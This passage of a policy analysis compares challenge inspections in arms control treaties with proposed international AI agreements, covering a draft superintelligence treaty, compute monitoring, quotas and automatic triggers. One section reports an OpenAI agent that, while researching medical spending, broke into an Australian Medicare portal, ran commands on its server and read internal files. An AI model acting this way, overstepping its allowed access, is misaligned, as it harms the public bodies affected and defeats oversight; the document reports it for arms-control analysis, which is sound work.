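| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member | Yes | None | 31 of 41 Council members | None reported by late November 2026 |

States have regularly used only the inspections that don't require them to accuse another state. How easily a host can block an inspection is a poorer predictor of use. Inspections were common under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, even though the host could refuse some of them. No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although such an inspection is almost impossible to block.

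Seven procedures are too few to prove much, and they differ in many ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a cleaner comparison because its routine and challenge inspections share an inspectorate, a membership and secrecy rules. Routine inspections are common, but no government requests challenge inspections, which, unlike routine ones, have to start with one government singling out another.

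### Quotas and the cost of finding nothing

A quota helps because it lets a country request an inspection without signaling suspicion. If a country is entitled to 18 inspections and uses all 18, nobody can infer from a single visit that it suspects that base. Unused inspections are wasted, so each side has a reason to keep requesting them. This prevents the long gaps that would make the next request a major event, as the workshop's participants feared with challenge inspections.

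Quotas also make it less awkward for an inspection to find no violation. When American inspectors counted the warheads on a Russian missile and found the declared number, they had confirmed Russia's data, which was a satisfactory result. A challenge inspection that found no violation might embarrass the government that demanded it, and in the earlier worked example that possibility was enough to make a request not worth the risk.

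Quotas work in these other treaties because the inspecting state can use them without giving a reason. Adding a quota to the existing challenge inspection would therefore achieve much less. If Britain were allowed two inspections a year but still had to state which provision Russia had broken, each request would remain an accusation.

### Reciprocity

New START gave the United States and Russia the same number of inspections. In 2022 Russia stopped admitting American inspectors, saying that travel restrictions kept it from inspecting in the United States while the Americans could still inspect in Russia. Reciprocity had given Russia a reason to take part, but it also gave Russia a respectable reason to stop, whether or not the restrictions were its real motive.

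The Chemical Weapons Convention is also formally reciprocal, but a state that requests a challenge inspection has to fear a retaliatory request. Under New START, the United States knew to expect up to 18 Russian inspections a year however many it carried out itself, so using more of its own quota did not provoke more Russian inspections.

States can also accept inspections that are not reciprocal. Most countries under IAEA safeguards admit the agency's routine inspectors without gaining the right to inspect nuclear sites elsewhere. Reciprocity therefore seems to matter most when governments inspect one another instead of relying on international staff.

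### Moving the accusation to an agency

When an agency requests an inspection, a government can avoid some of the diplomatic damage of accusing another government itself. The agency can also combine intelligence from several countries with its own measurements. The IAEA based its request to North Korea on laboratory work, which was harder to dismiss as American hostility than a speech by an American official would have been.

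Still, an agency that requests a special inspection risks losing the state's cooperation, which it needs for all its routine work there, and a refusal exposes the limits of its authority. The best-known results of special inspections in more than three decades are one invited inspection and one refusal. This record does not suggest that accusations would become common if an agency made them instead of states.

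The Mine Ban case is weaker evidence on this point because the Secretary-General only passed on Thailand's request. Thailand still made the accusation, wrote the letters and presented the evidence. The same would be true of any procedure in which an international official mainly forwards messages.

### What inspectors are allowed to look for

It is easier for a state to admit inspectors who are looking for a few specific things, because it knows what they need to see. Under the conventional forces treaty, inspectors were looking for equipment such as tanks, so they had no right to enter a building whose only doors were two metres wide or less. A New START team could count warheads without learning how they worked. Chemical weapons inspectors, however, may need to examine pipes, waste, purchase orders and laboratory notebooks, any of which could reveal a secret unrelated to weapons.

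An inspection right can go unused even when the question to be settled is narrow. Thailand wanted outsiders to investigate whether someone had recently laid mines beside a particular path, which is a very narrow question, but Cambodia resisted and the other members were evidently unwilling to override it.

The quota treaties also succeeded in large part because they did not require inspectors to search for undeclared weapons. New START inspectors went to known bases to check a list that the other side had supplied. The illustrative 65% chance of catching a country that had overloaded a tenth of its missiles depended on inspectors being able to choose from all of them. If a country instead hid one nerve-agent laboratory among 10,000 buildings, a year's quota of ten random visits would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

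A quota of inspections could let a government act on its intelligence without revealing it, though it would not help inspectors work out where to look for a hidden programme. A state that suspected one laboratory could visit it along with several places it had no particular reason to inspect, and the host would have to guess which one it suspected. Britain's 1989 proposal for ad hoc inspections of chemical plants, which required no allegation, would have come close to this. The conventional forces treaty came closer still, since inspectors could choose undeclared areas without giving a reason, but a host with something to hide could send them elsewhere.

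## Inspection and complaint clauses proposed for AI agreements

No agreement in force lets one state inspect another's AI development. Researchers have proposed agreements that would, and the most detailed one has an inspection clause modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty in 15 articles, with explanatory notes on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, but their draft includes deadlines and voting rules, so readers can work out how it would handle a suspected violation.

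### What a member could be accused of

The draft measures AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members may not train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and smaller ones do not. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

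Members must also keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility they have declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to show only that the unauthorised training took place, which would make accusations easier to prove than under the Biological Weapons Convention, where guilt often depends on purpose.

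### Who may demand an inspection and who decides

Any member may request a challenge inspection if it has "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, a standard that the draft does not define. The information could come from satellites, other intelligence or whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum. The treaty's own staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would also analyse such information. The treaty's governing council could propose an inspection based on that analysis, so the accusation need not come from a government.

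The council at first has only two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to an inspection, and the draft does not require an accused member to recuse itself. Either country could therefore block any inspection on its own soil or any inspection of an ally.

The draft clause requires a vote to start an inspection, whereas under the treaty it is modelled on, an inspection goes ahead unless a vote stops it. In this respect the draft is closer to the biological convention's complaint procedure, which is subject to a veto.

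| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start an inspection | Any member | Any member, or the council itself |
| What lets it go ahead | Fewer than 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it within 12 hours | The United States and China both agree |
| Time before inspectors enter | About five days after notice, if the host uses all its time | 24 hours after the council's decision |
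| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member's territory |
| Who inspects | OPCW inspectors, none of them from the requesting or inspected state | People whom both states have approved |
| Length of the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | Not specified |

Under the draft, a training run above 10^22 FLOP cannot start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side can therefore block a run by refusing, whereas disagreement over a challenge inspection prevents the inspection.

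Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it can act quickly and reflects which countries matter most in AI. The United States and China might also refuse to sign an agreement that let others send inspectors into their secret sites. But the draft's notes describe mutual suspicion between these two countries as an especially acute problem, and the inspection clause would work best against other countries.

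Another provision could discourage members from sharing evidence. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Taken literally, this means China would receive any intelligence that Japan gave the body about a hidden Chinese data centre. The draft also requires the body to protect state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, and according to its notes, intelligence services must be able to trust the body. A real treaty would have to resolve this conflict.

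### Deadlines in hours and days

A member with a concern can begin by asking another member for an explanation. That member must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer does not settle the matter, the member that asked can ask the council for an inspection.

Once the council agrees to an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, other members may watch the site, and officials from a member state may search any person or vehicle leaving it. These searches would stop employees from carrying evidence home, which the chemical convention's exit-monitoring rules do not prevent. However, the council has no deadline for its decision, so a long argument between Washington and Beijing could delay an inspection by far more time than the short deadlines save.

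By the figures in the draft's appendix, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to reach the banned level of training. If a state took its full five days to answer a question and another day to open the site, the cluster could complete five banned runs before inspectors arrived.

According to the notes, intelligence services could probably find a cluster that large from its buildings and power use. It is uncertain whether they could find one of 1,000 chips, and clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to reach the banned level. Inspectors could interrupt that run only if someone became suspicious in its first few days and the council agreed quickly.

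Inspectors who got inside a data centre would recognise it immediately from its server racks and cooling equipment. They would find it harder to work out what the machines had been used for, especially if the operator had been deleting files for the 24 hours before they entered.

### What inspectors may see

Under the draft, a member must report all the training code and data before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the technical body's staff can examine them under supervision. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. Military and intelligence data centres can have less intrusive checks, with more automated equipment and fewer visits by foreigners.

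The challenge inspection clause has no equivalent list. It requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to report only what is relevant to the agreement. It does not specify whether they may copy logs, question staff or examine the contents of a chip's memory. An AI treaty would need practice inspections like those used to develop the chemical convention's managed access before inspectors visited a secret government computing centre. The draft leaves many technical details to unwritten annexes.

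The host could also dispute the choice of inspectors, because it and the requesting state must both approve them. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved people, which would avoid a last-minute argument. A state could still weaken later inspections by approving only people it expected to be lenient.

### After a refusal or a violation

A host that kept inspectors out would break its duty to grant access, but the draft sets no specific penalty. The council would have to find a violation under the article on disputes. It could then order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Each of these decisions again needs the support of both the United States and China.

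Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could make refusal less ambiguous by defining a lack of cooperation as a violation in itself. Alternatively, members could presume that it indicates a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The accuser would then benefit from a refusal even if nobody learned what was inside the building.

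Protective Actions include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. Any member may take them against a state or group if it has "credible evidence" of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. Force is supposed to be a last resort, and except in emergencies, members should first try other measures. The draft's examples of these measures include economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but not inspection.

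The council reviews a Protective Action only after it has begun. Since its decisions require consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. On paper, a member can therefore bomb a suspected data centre without anyone's consent, although it would need the consent of two governments to inspect it. The 2018 strikes on Syria showed that governments may choose force even when they could have requested an inspection.

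Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for the council's ruling before acting. They also argue that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that stating the threat openly deters violators and lets the treaty limit the use of force. This is a reasonable argument for rules about force, but it does not explain why inspection should need more votes.

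To leave the treaty, a persistent violator would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other members could still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. However, according to the notes, penalties did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Monitoring that does not need an accuser

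Challenge inspections are a small part of the draft. Most checking is continuous and takes place at declared data centres, and it may use resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and devices on the chips. Operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors may rerun some of the work to check these declarations. If the technical body cannot be confident that an owner's chips comply, the owner must switch them off.

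When there is doubt about a declared data centre, its operator has to satisfy the monitors or stop, so no government needs to demand an inspection. But the council's two members can veto the technical body's decisions, so either could try to protect its own data centres from an order to stop.

Other proposals rely on continuous monitoring even more. The scheme that Baker and colleagues describe has six layers:

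- security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

None of these is an inspection that one state demands of another, although intelligence or a whistleblower might well lead to an accusation. The scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Its layers are meant to be largely independent, so that if a violator defeats one, another may still detect the violation. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined government.

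Suppose each of the three layers that rely on people had a 40% chance of revealing a violation. If the layers were fully independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 78%. But a small, loyal team working in a secure building could defeat all three for the same reasons, which would make the true chance lower.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey many of the same methods and point out that access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most technical methods would take years to develop. These would be regular visits to known sites, so nobody would have to make an accusation to justify them.

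Their survey also describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records how its chips are used and shows that too little chip time remains for a banned training run. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. On the draft treaty's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so monitors would have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time to rule out one banned run.

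*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compute "pause button". In one version, each chip is licensed to perform only a certain amount of computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down severely until an outside authority renews the licence. The authority could pause a suspicious project by withholding the renewal, without sending anyone to the site. A software update could add this mechanism to existing chips within about a year, but a well-resourced state might be able to tamper with it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years to develop.

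The pause button proposal combines continuous monitoring of known chips with a right to request challenge inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding its limits. That right is taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### How the proposals treat the chemical precedent

The draft treaty's notes name the chemical convention as the model for its challenge inspections, but they do not mention that no state has ever requested one under that convention. They caution that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will be effective. Even feasibility is more than the chemical precedent establishes, since it shows only that governments will sign a treaty with such a clause and can rehearse the procedure, not that any of them will use it.

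The notes also group the chemical convention with START I and another nuclear treaty as agreements that combined intelligence with "challenge-like" inspections. This grouping obscures an important difference, because START I's yearly quota of inspections required no accusation. Under the draft, by contrast, a state need not accept more than 20 inspections a year, and each one requires evidence of dangerous activity and the council's approval.

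In their account of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Al Ramiah and colleagues list challenge inspections among the OPCW's tools without noting that they have never been used. They write that the system as a whole makes it difficult to hide a weapons programme. Syria's hidden bombs and rockets are evidence against this. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the convention is hard to enforce against powerful or uncooperative states.

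The summaries of the other two papers do not discuss the chemical precedent. Their proposals depend on it less because they mostly involve monitoring known computers instead of waiting for an accusation.

Agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they were not developed independently. Scher helped write both the survey and the draft treaty, and most of the pause button's mechanisms come from the survey.

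### Detecting automated AI research

An agreement might also limit AI systems that do AI research, since they could speed up the development of more capable systems. The draft treaty restricts certain research whether people or machines do it, so its monitors would not need to tell the two apart. A milder agreement might allow research but require an inspection or a pause once AI systems were doing enough of it. Monitors would then have to detect who or what was doing the research, which computers it ran on, and how much the AI systems were speeding it up.

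The main evidence of who did the work would be usage logs, which can show the tasks given to an AI system and what it produced. Logs would not always be enough, though. If a researcher asked a system for ten ideas, chose one and let the system test it, the two governments could reasonably disagree about whether that experiment was automated. Monitors would need an agreed way of counting such cases before they looked at any logs.

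Staff could explain what the logs don't record. The draft provides for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and for auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. According to estimates in its notes, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with a core group probably in the hundreds, so tracking many of them may be feasible.

Automation would make insider reports less useful because fewer people would know about a secret project. If each person involved had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 200 staff would have about an 87% chance of exposure. With AI systems doing most of the work and only 20 staff, the chance would fall to about 18%.

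Finding the right computers is also difficult. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would hinder large training runs but still allow inference, the use of a trained model. Inference includes AI systems doing research as well as chatbots answering customers. A data centre could therefore comply with this limit while thousands of copies of a model worked on designing its successor, and an inspector who counted the chips and checked the cables would have no reason to object.

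Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is being used for dangerous research. In August 2025, they judged that models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. An agreement reached later would therefore need closer supervision of how people use AI, including customers who have nothing to do with AI research.

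The speed-up may be the hardest of the three to measure because it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without the AI systems. One possible sign is the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability, which has been falling by a factor of three each year, according to the draft's notes. If research suddenly went twice as fast, it might fall by a factor of nine a year. But human discoveries can also cause sudden drops. The notes cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of normal progress at once.

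Records of how developers trained a model could provide some of the missing evidence. The draft limits larger training runs to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the training code would suggest restricted research. The technical body could also test whether new models were more capable than their computation would predict, and check the training data for signs that a developer was preparing a model to do AI research. These checks would work only for models that developers declared, and they would reveal new research without showing whether a person or a machine had done it.

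Logs and training records are much easier to destroy than traces of nerve agent in a factory's pipes. Inspectors who arrived 24 hours after the council's decision might find working computers but no record of what they had done. A trigger based on automated research would therefore depend on records that the operator could not alter, and the recording equipment would have to be installed before anyone suspected a violation. A challenge inspection would still be useful for checking whether an undeclared data centre existed.

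### Steps short of a treaty

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole treaty at once. They suggest that the United States and China begin with hotlines and joint declarations, then make yearly confidential disclosures about their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. Binding limits and inspections would come later.

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. Both resemble the early steps in this plan. Such a channel lets a worried government raise a question, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can make private enquiries. It does not by itself give either government a right to inspect the other's data centres.

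## Whether states would hesitate to accuse each other over AI

No AI agreement with inspections is in force, so any view of how governments would behave under one is an inference. That inference can draw on their record with other weapons treaties, the kind of evidence that AI work leaves behind, and a few events of 2026.

States that suspect a chemical weapons violation have to consider whether an accusation would expose their sources, lead to an inspection that finds nothing, provoke retaliation or disrupt other business. An AI agreement would probably worsen some of these problems and ease others.

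### What an accuser could cite

An accusation is more persuasive if other governments can check the evidence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts on either side could check such a measurement against an agreed standard.

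Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers are developing methods for examining a neural network's internal workings, but these don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A limit on the computation used in training concerns chips, electricity and time, all of which inspectors can measure. But inspectors have no instrument like the neutron detector for checking a limit on what a model can do, or on how much research AI systems carry out.

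Automated research illustrates the problem. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic designed the measure and used its own models to make the ratings.

Suppose an agreement required a pause once AI systems led 25% of a company's research. A rival government could quote Anthropic's figure of 26% but would have no measurement of its own. Anthropic could reply that its models' ratings might be wrong by a percentage point or two, or that the agreement defined "leads" differently. Companies would also have less reason to publish such figures if foreign governments could use them to justify an inspection.

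### Australia's complaint to OpenAI

A 2026 break-in at an Australian government website shows how much an accuser may depend on the accused for evidence. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

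The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

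Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

An intelligence service would watch a rival's main AI projects much more closely than anyone had watched a portal for health statistics. But it would be trying to learn what had happened on foreign computers. In this case the agent had entered the Australian government's own server, and the government still needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had done.

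Australia complained quickly once it understood the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express "extreme concern", and then made the breach public. He set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026).

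AP's account mentions a complaint to the company but none to the US government. Australia may have raised the matter with Washington in private, but Australia had little reason to protest, since nobody had alleged that the US government directed the agent. AI agents had also infiltrated American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain why there had been several breaches.

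Australia had a lot of other business with the United States. It was counting on American help to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under a A$368 billion plan. Around the start of September, its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met the US defense secretary at the Pentagon. The same week, he met OpenAI and other technology companies in San Francisco as his government sought American investment in Australian data centres, according to The Nightly's *Pete Hegseth tells Australian Deputy PM the US’s allies must invest*. Washington had also criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). No public evidence links any of this to how Australia handled the breach.

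The case suggests that governments find it fairly easy to accuse a foreign company. An international agreement would probably make this harder, because each member would have to answer for the companies on its territory. A formal complaint about OpenAI would then be a complaint against the United States.

### Costs that would probably be higher

Letting inspectors in would probably be riskier under an AI treaty than under a chemical weapons treaty. An inspector at a chemical plant might notice a trade secret, but someone who copied a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would have most of what its developer had spent a fortune to make. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft treaty. The accuser would also have to weigh this risk, since it might have to admit inspectors in return.

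Some technical methods could reduce the risk of leaks. For example, inspectors could rerun part of a company's declared work in a data centre that both governments trusted, to check whether the company had described it truthfully. But Scher and Thiergart consider such a data centre "a tall order".

Retaliation would also be easy. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would be the most likely to accuse and to be accused. If one demanded to see a data centre, the other could demand to see one in return within days. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, both must agree to every inspection, so the accused state could withhold consent until it got access to a site it wanted to see.

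Rivalry alone does not prevent inspections. The United States and Russia regularly inspected each other's missile bases under New START, but neither had to accuse the other first. If an AI agreement required an accusation before an inspection, smaller countries might be even more cautious than the United States and China. Those that relied on American or Chinese chips and cloud services could suffer retaliation even if no inspector visited them.

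A state that demanded an AI inspection which found nothing would probably be at least as embarrassed as it would be under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Large data centres are easy to notice, but most have legitimate uses, so governments could suspect many that turned out to be harmless. A guilty operator could also delete its records or move them elsewhere during the notice period.

An accusation could also do more damage to other business between the two powers, because AI is central to their economic and military competition. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note. An accused country could claim that an inspection was really meant to justify more restrictions or help the accuser's companies.

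### Costs that would probably be lower

An accuser might find it easier to protect its sources if the suspected violation involved a large building. Anyone can buy satellite images of a construction site, so a government could cite them without revealing a spy or a tapped telephone. But if the only evidence came from an employee of a small research group, the details of the accusation might identify that person.

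Violations could also occur outside large data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits the training of one model across separate data centres, could allow a large run to be carried out across several sites with about 5,000 chips each. They expect a state breaking a ban on large runs to try to hide it, perhaps in this way. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

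Chip records could also give an accuser evidence it could safely share. If a country had bought 100,000 chips and inspectors could account for only 90,000, any government could ask about the other 10,000 without revealing a secret. The missing chips might be broken, smuggled abroad or wrongly counted, but the country would find it hard to dismiss the question as invented.

States would be less tempted to wait for someone else to act than the chemical convention's 193 members are, because only two countries lead the field in AI. If China broke an AI agreement, the United States would suffer much of the harm and would have better intelligence than almost anyone else, so it would have little reason to wait. The same would be true of China if the United States broke the agreement.

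Staying silent about a violation could also be riskier with AI than with chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A state that ignored a real violation could therefore lose its lead within a year. A hidden stock of nerve agent is dangerous, but it would be unlikely to shift the balance between two great powers that quickly.

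A government that feared falling behind could resume its own banned training or try to sabotage its rival's instead of requesting an inspection. It might prefer one of these options if it expected inspectors to arrive late and find nothing. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

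### The calculation with other detection rates

The earlier example of a chemical weapons accusation can show how much the chance of detection matters. The accuser was 80% sure of a violation, and inspectors had a 30% chance of proving a violation if there was one. Proof was worth 100 points to the accuser and finding nothing was worth −40, while exposed sources and retaliation subtracted 20 either way.

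For AI, suppose the chance of proving a real violation were only 10% at a small, hidden cluster whose operator had deleted its records, and 70% at a large data centre with continuous monitoring. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of proving a real violation | Overall chance of success | Expected value of a request | Extra harm from an unstopped violation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
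| 10% | 8% | −48.8 | 610 |
| 30% | 24% | −26.4 | 110 |
| 70% | 56% | +18.4 | None |

The last column includes the further harm that a continuing violation would do to the accuser, on the assumption that only a successful inspection would stop it. At a 30% detection rate, a request would be worthwhile only if this harm were at least 110 points. At 10%, the harm would have to be at least 610 points, because an inspection that usually failed would do little to relieve the accuser's fear of losing the race.

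A high detection rate might not make a request worthwhile if retaliation were also worse. If the harm from exposed sources and retaliation were 40 points instead of 20, the value of a request with a 70% detection rate would fall from +18.4 to −1.6. Continuous monitoring would therefore have to improve detection without giving the accused many new ways to retaliate.

Better detection would also make a null result more informative. If an accuser is 80% confident of a violation and inspectors find nothing, its confidence should fall to about 55% if inspections detect 70% of violations, but only to about 78% if they detect 10%. With better detection, an innocent state would have more to gain from a thorough inspection, and a mistaken accuser would have less excuse for persisting.

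The 70% detection rate would apply mostly to declared data centres, where continuous monitoring might reveal a violation without any state having to accuse another. Challenge inspections would be needed mainly for hidden sites, where the detection rate would probably be much lower. Better monitoring of declared sites would therefore do little to make governments more willing to accuse each other over hidden ones, unless it also produced evidence of hidden sites, such as a list of missing chips.

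### Quotas

An AI treaty could follow New START and entitle each side to a yearly quota of inspections without having to give a reason. Scher and colleagues' draft also sets a yearly limit, but every inspection must start from a suspicion.

A government that could inspect any site would be tempted to choose the laboratory whose secrets it most wanted. The host would expect this and might either refuse to sign the agreement or move its best work to military sites with weaker inspection rules.

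Governments could reduce the temptation by limiting what inspectors do. On a quota visit, inspectors might count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and check the cables between machines, without reading code or touching storage devices. This would be enough to check limits on hardware, but checking limits on research would still require usage logs.

Some countries might accept quotas in return for better access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could check how buyers used exported AI chips, the United States could replace some of its broad export bans with narrower rules. Its companies could then sell more. China would have a reason to admit inspectors even if it did not trust them, but the United States would have to believe the checks worked before relaxing its restrictions.

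### Random selection

The agreement could also have inspectors visit sites chosen at random. Nobody would have picked the site, so a visit would not be an accusation, and a government could not use its inspections to target a rival's most valuable laboratory.

A purely random draw would ignore what governments already knew. If one of a country's 500 declared data centres was breaking the rules and inspectors visited 20 of them each year, they would have only a 4% chance of visiting that one in a given year. The draw would also leave out any undeclared sites.

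Giving suspected sites more chances in the draw would help if those sites had been declared. Suppose inspectors put 50 tickets in the draw for a suspected data centre and one for each of the other 499. Over 20 draws, they would have about an 85% chance of choosing the suspected centre at least once. They would also visit many sites that nobody suspected, so the host could not tell from one visit whether it was under suspicion.

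This would work only if the weights in the draw stayed secret and both governments trusted whoever set them. If inspectors kept returning to the same building, its owner would soon guess why. A host could also claim that a rival had rigged the draw, which inspectors would find hard to disprove without revealing the weights. A possible compromise is to seal the weights and let both sides examine them a year later, when most of the intelligence behind them might be less sensitive.

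### Inspections started by an agency

The treaty's own staff could request an inspection when their records were inconsistent. Under an AI treaty, they might compare the number of chips factories had shipped with the number inspectors had counted, or a data centre's electricity use with the work its operator had declared. The accused state would then be disputing a discrepancy in the agency's records rather than a rival government's accusation.

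The International Atomic Energy Agency's reluctance to demand a special inspection in Syria suggests that an AI agency might still hesitate to demand one. It would depend on the United States and China for money, intelligence and routine access to their data centres, so its director might avoid confronting either country unless the evidence was overwhelming.

Clear rules could leave the director less discretion. The treaty might require the agency to request access whenever more than a set number of chips remained unexplained for 30 days, and let the inspection go ahead unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. Members could also pay for several inspections in advance, so that neither power could block one by withholding its dues. The agency still couldn't force its way in, but a host that refused would be breaking a rule that applied to everyone, which would make it harder to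 claim that a rival had singled it out.

### Automatic triggers

Monitoring equipment could go further and remove the need for anyone to decide whether to call an inspection. If a power meter, a device on a cable or a log stored on a chip recorded something outside agreed limits, inspectors would have to visit, even if no government or official suspected a violation.

States would instead argue about where to set the limits and how many false alarms to tolerate. Suppose inspectors monitored 1,000 data centres, each with a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm on any given day. Inspectors would face about 365 false alarms a year. If there were one real violation a year and the equipment always detected it, fewer than one alarm in 300 would be genuine. Governments would soon want looser limits, which would let more violations through. A violator could also set off alarms on purpose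 until inspectors stopped taking them seriously.

Scher and Thiergart's findings suggest that states' reluctance to accuse each other over AI could be a serious problem. They think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips were doing from outside measurements such as power use, particularly if a government was trying to disguise it. A sudden rise in power use might come from a banned training run or from a popular new chatbot.

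Requiring two kinds of equipment to raise the alarm on the same day would reduce false alarms. If their errors were independent, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, the 1,000 data centres would produce about one false alarm every three years. But more violations would be missed, because if each device had a 90% chance of detecting a violation, both would detect it only 81% of the time. Their errors also might not be independent, since one power cut could set off both.

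Inspectors could also respond in stages, first asking the operator for its records and visiting only if these did not explain the alarm. Baker and colleagues advise caution about monitoring tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. By that standard, inspectors might visit a data centre after an alarm, but the alarm should not automatically shut down the centre's chips.

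States may still find it easier to argue about limits than about whether one of them has broken the rules. Governments would set most of the limits before anyone knew whose data centre would exceed them, when each would have reasons to want rules neither too strict nor too loose. But after the first serious alarm, the state whose data centre triggered it would probably blame faulty equipment. Someone would then have to decide whether to believe that explanation, and rejecting it could still amount to an accusation.

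For rules on automated research, the dispute would start earlier because the quantity is hard to define. A trigger based on a figure like Anthropic's would depend on who rated the work. If the company's own models rated it, other governments would suspect that the rating was too low. Foreign inspectors would have to read detailed descriptions of the company's research to rate it, and those are among its most valuable secrets.

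### Protected whistleblowers

Employees could report violations directly to the treaty's staff, who could then request an inspection without any government having to reveal its intelligence. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes would probably be effective and could check a wide range of claims, including claims about how a developer built a model. Baker and colleagues favour programmes with a narrow scope in which employees report privately. This would let someone report a hidden training run without publishing the company's designs.

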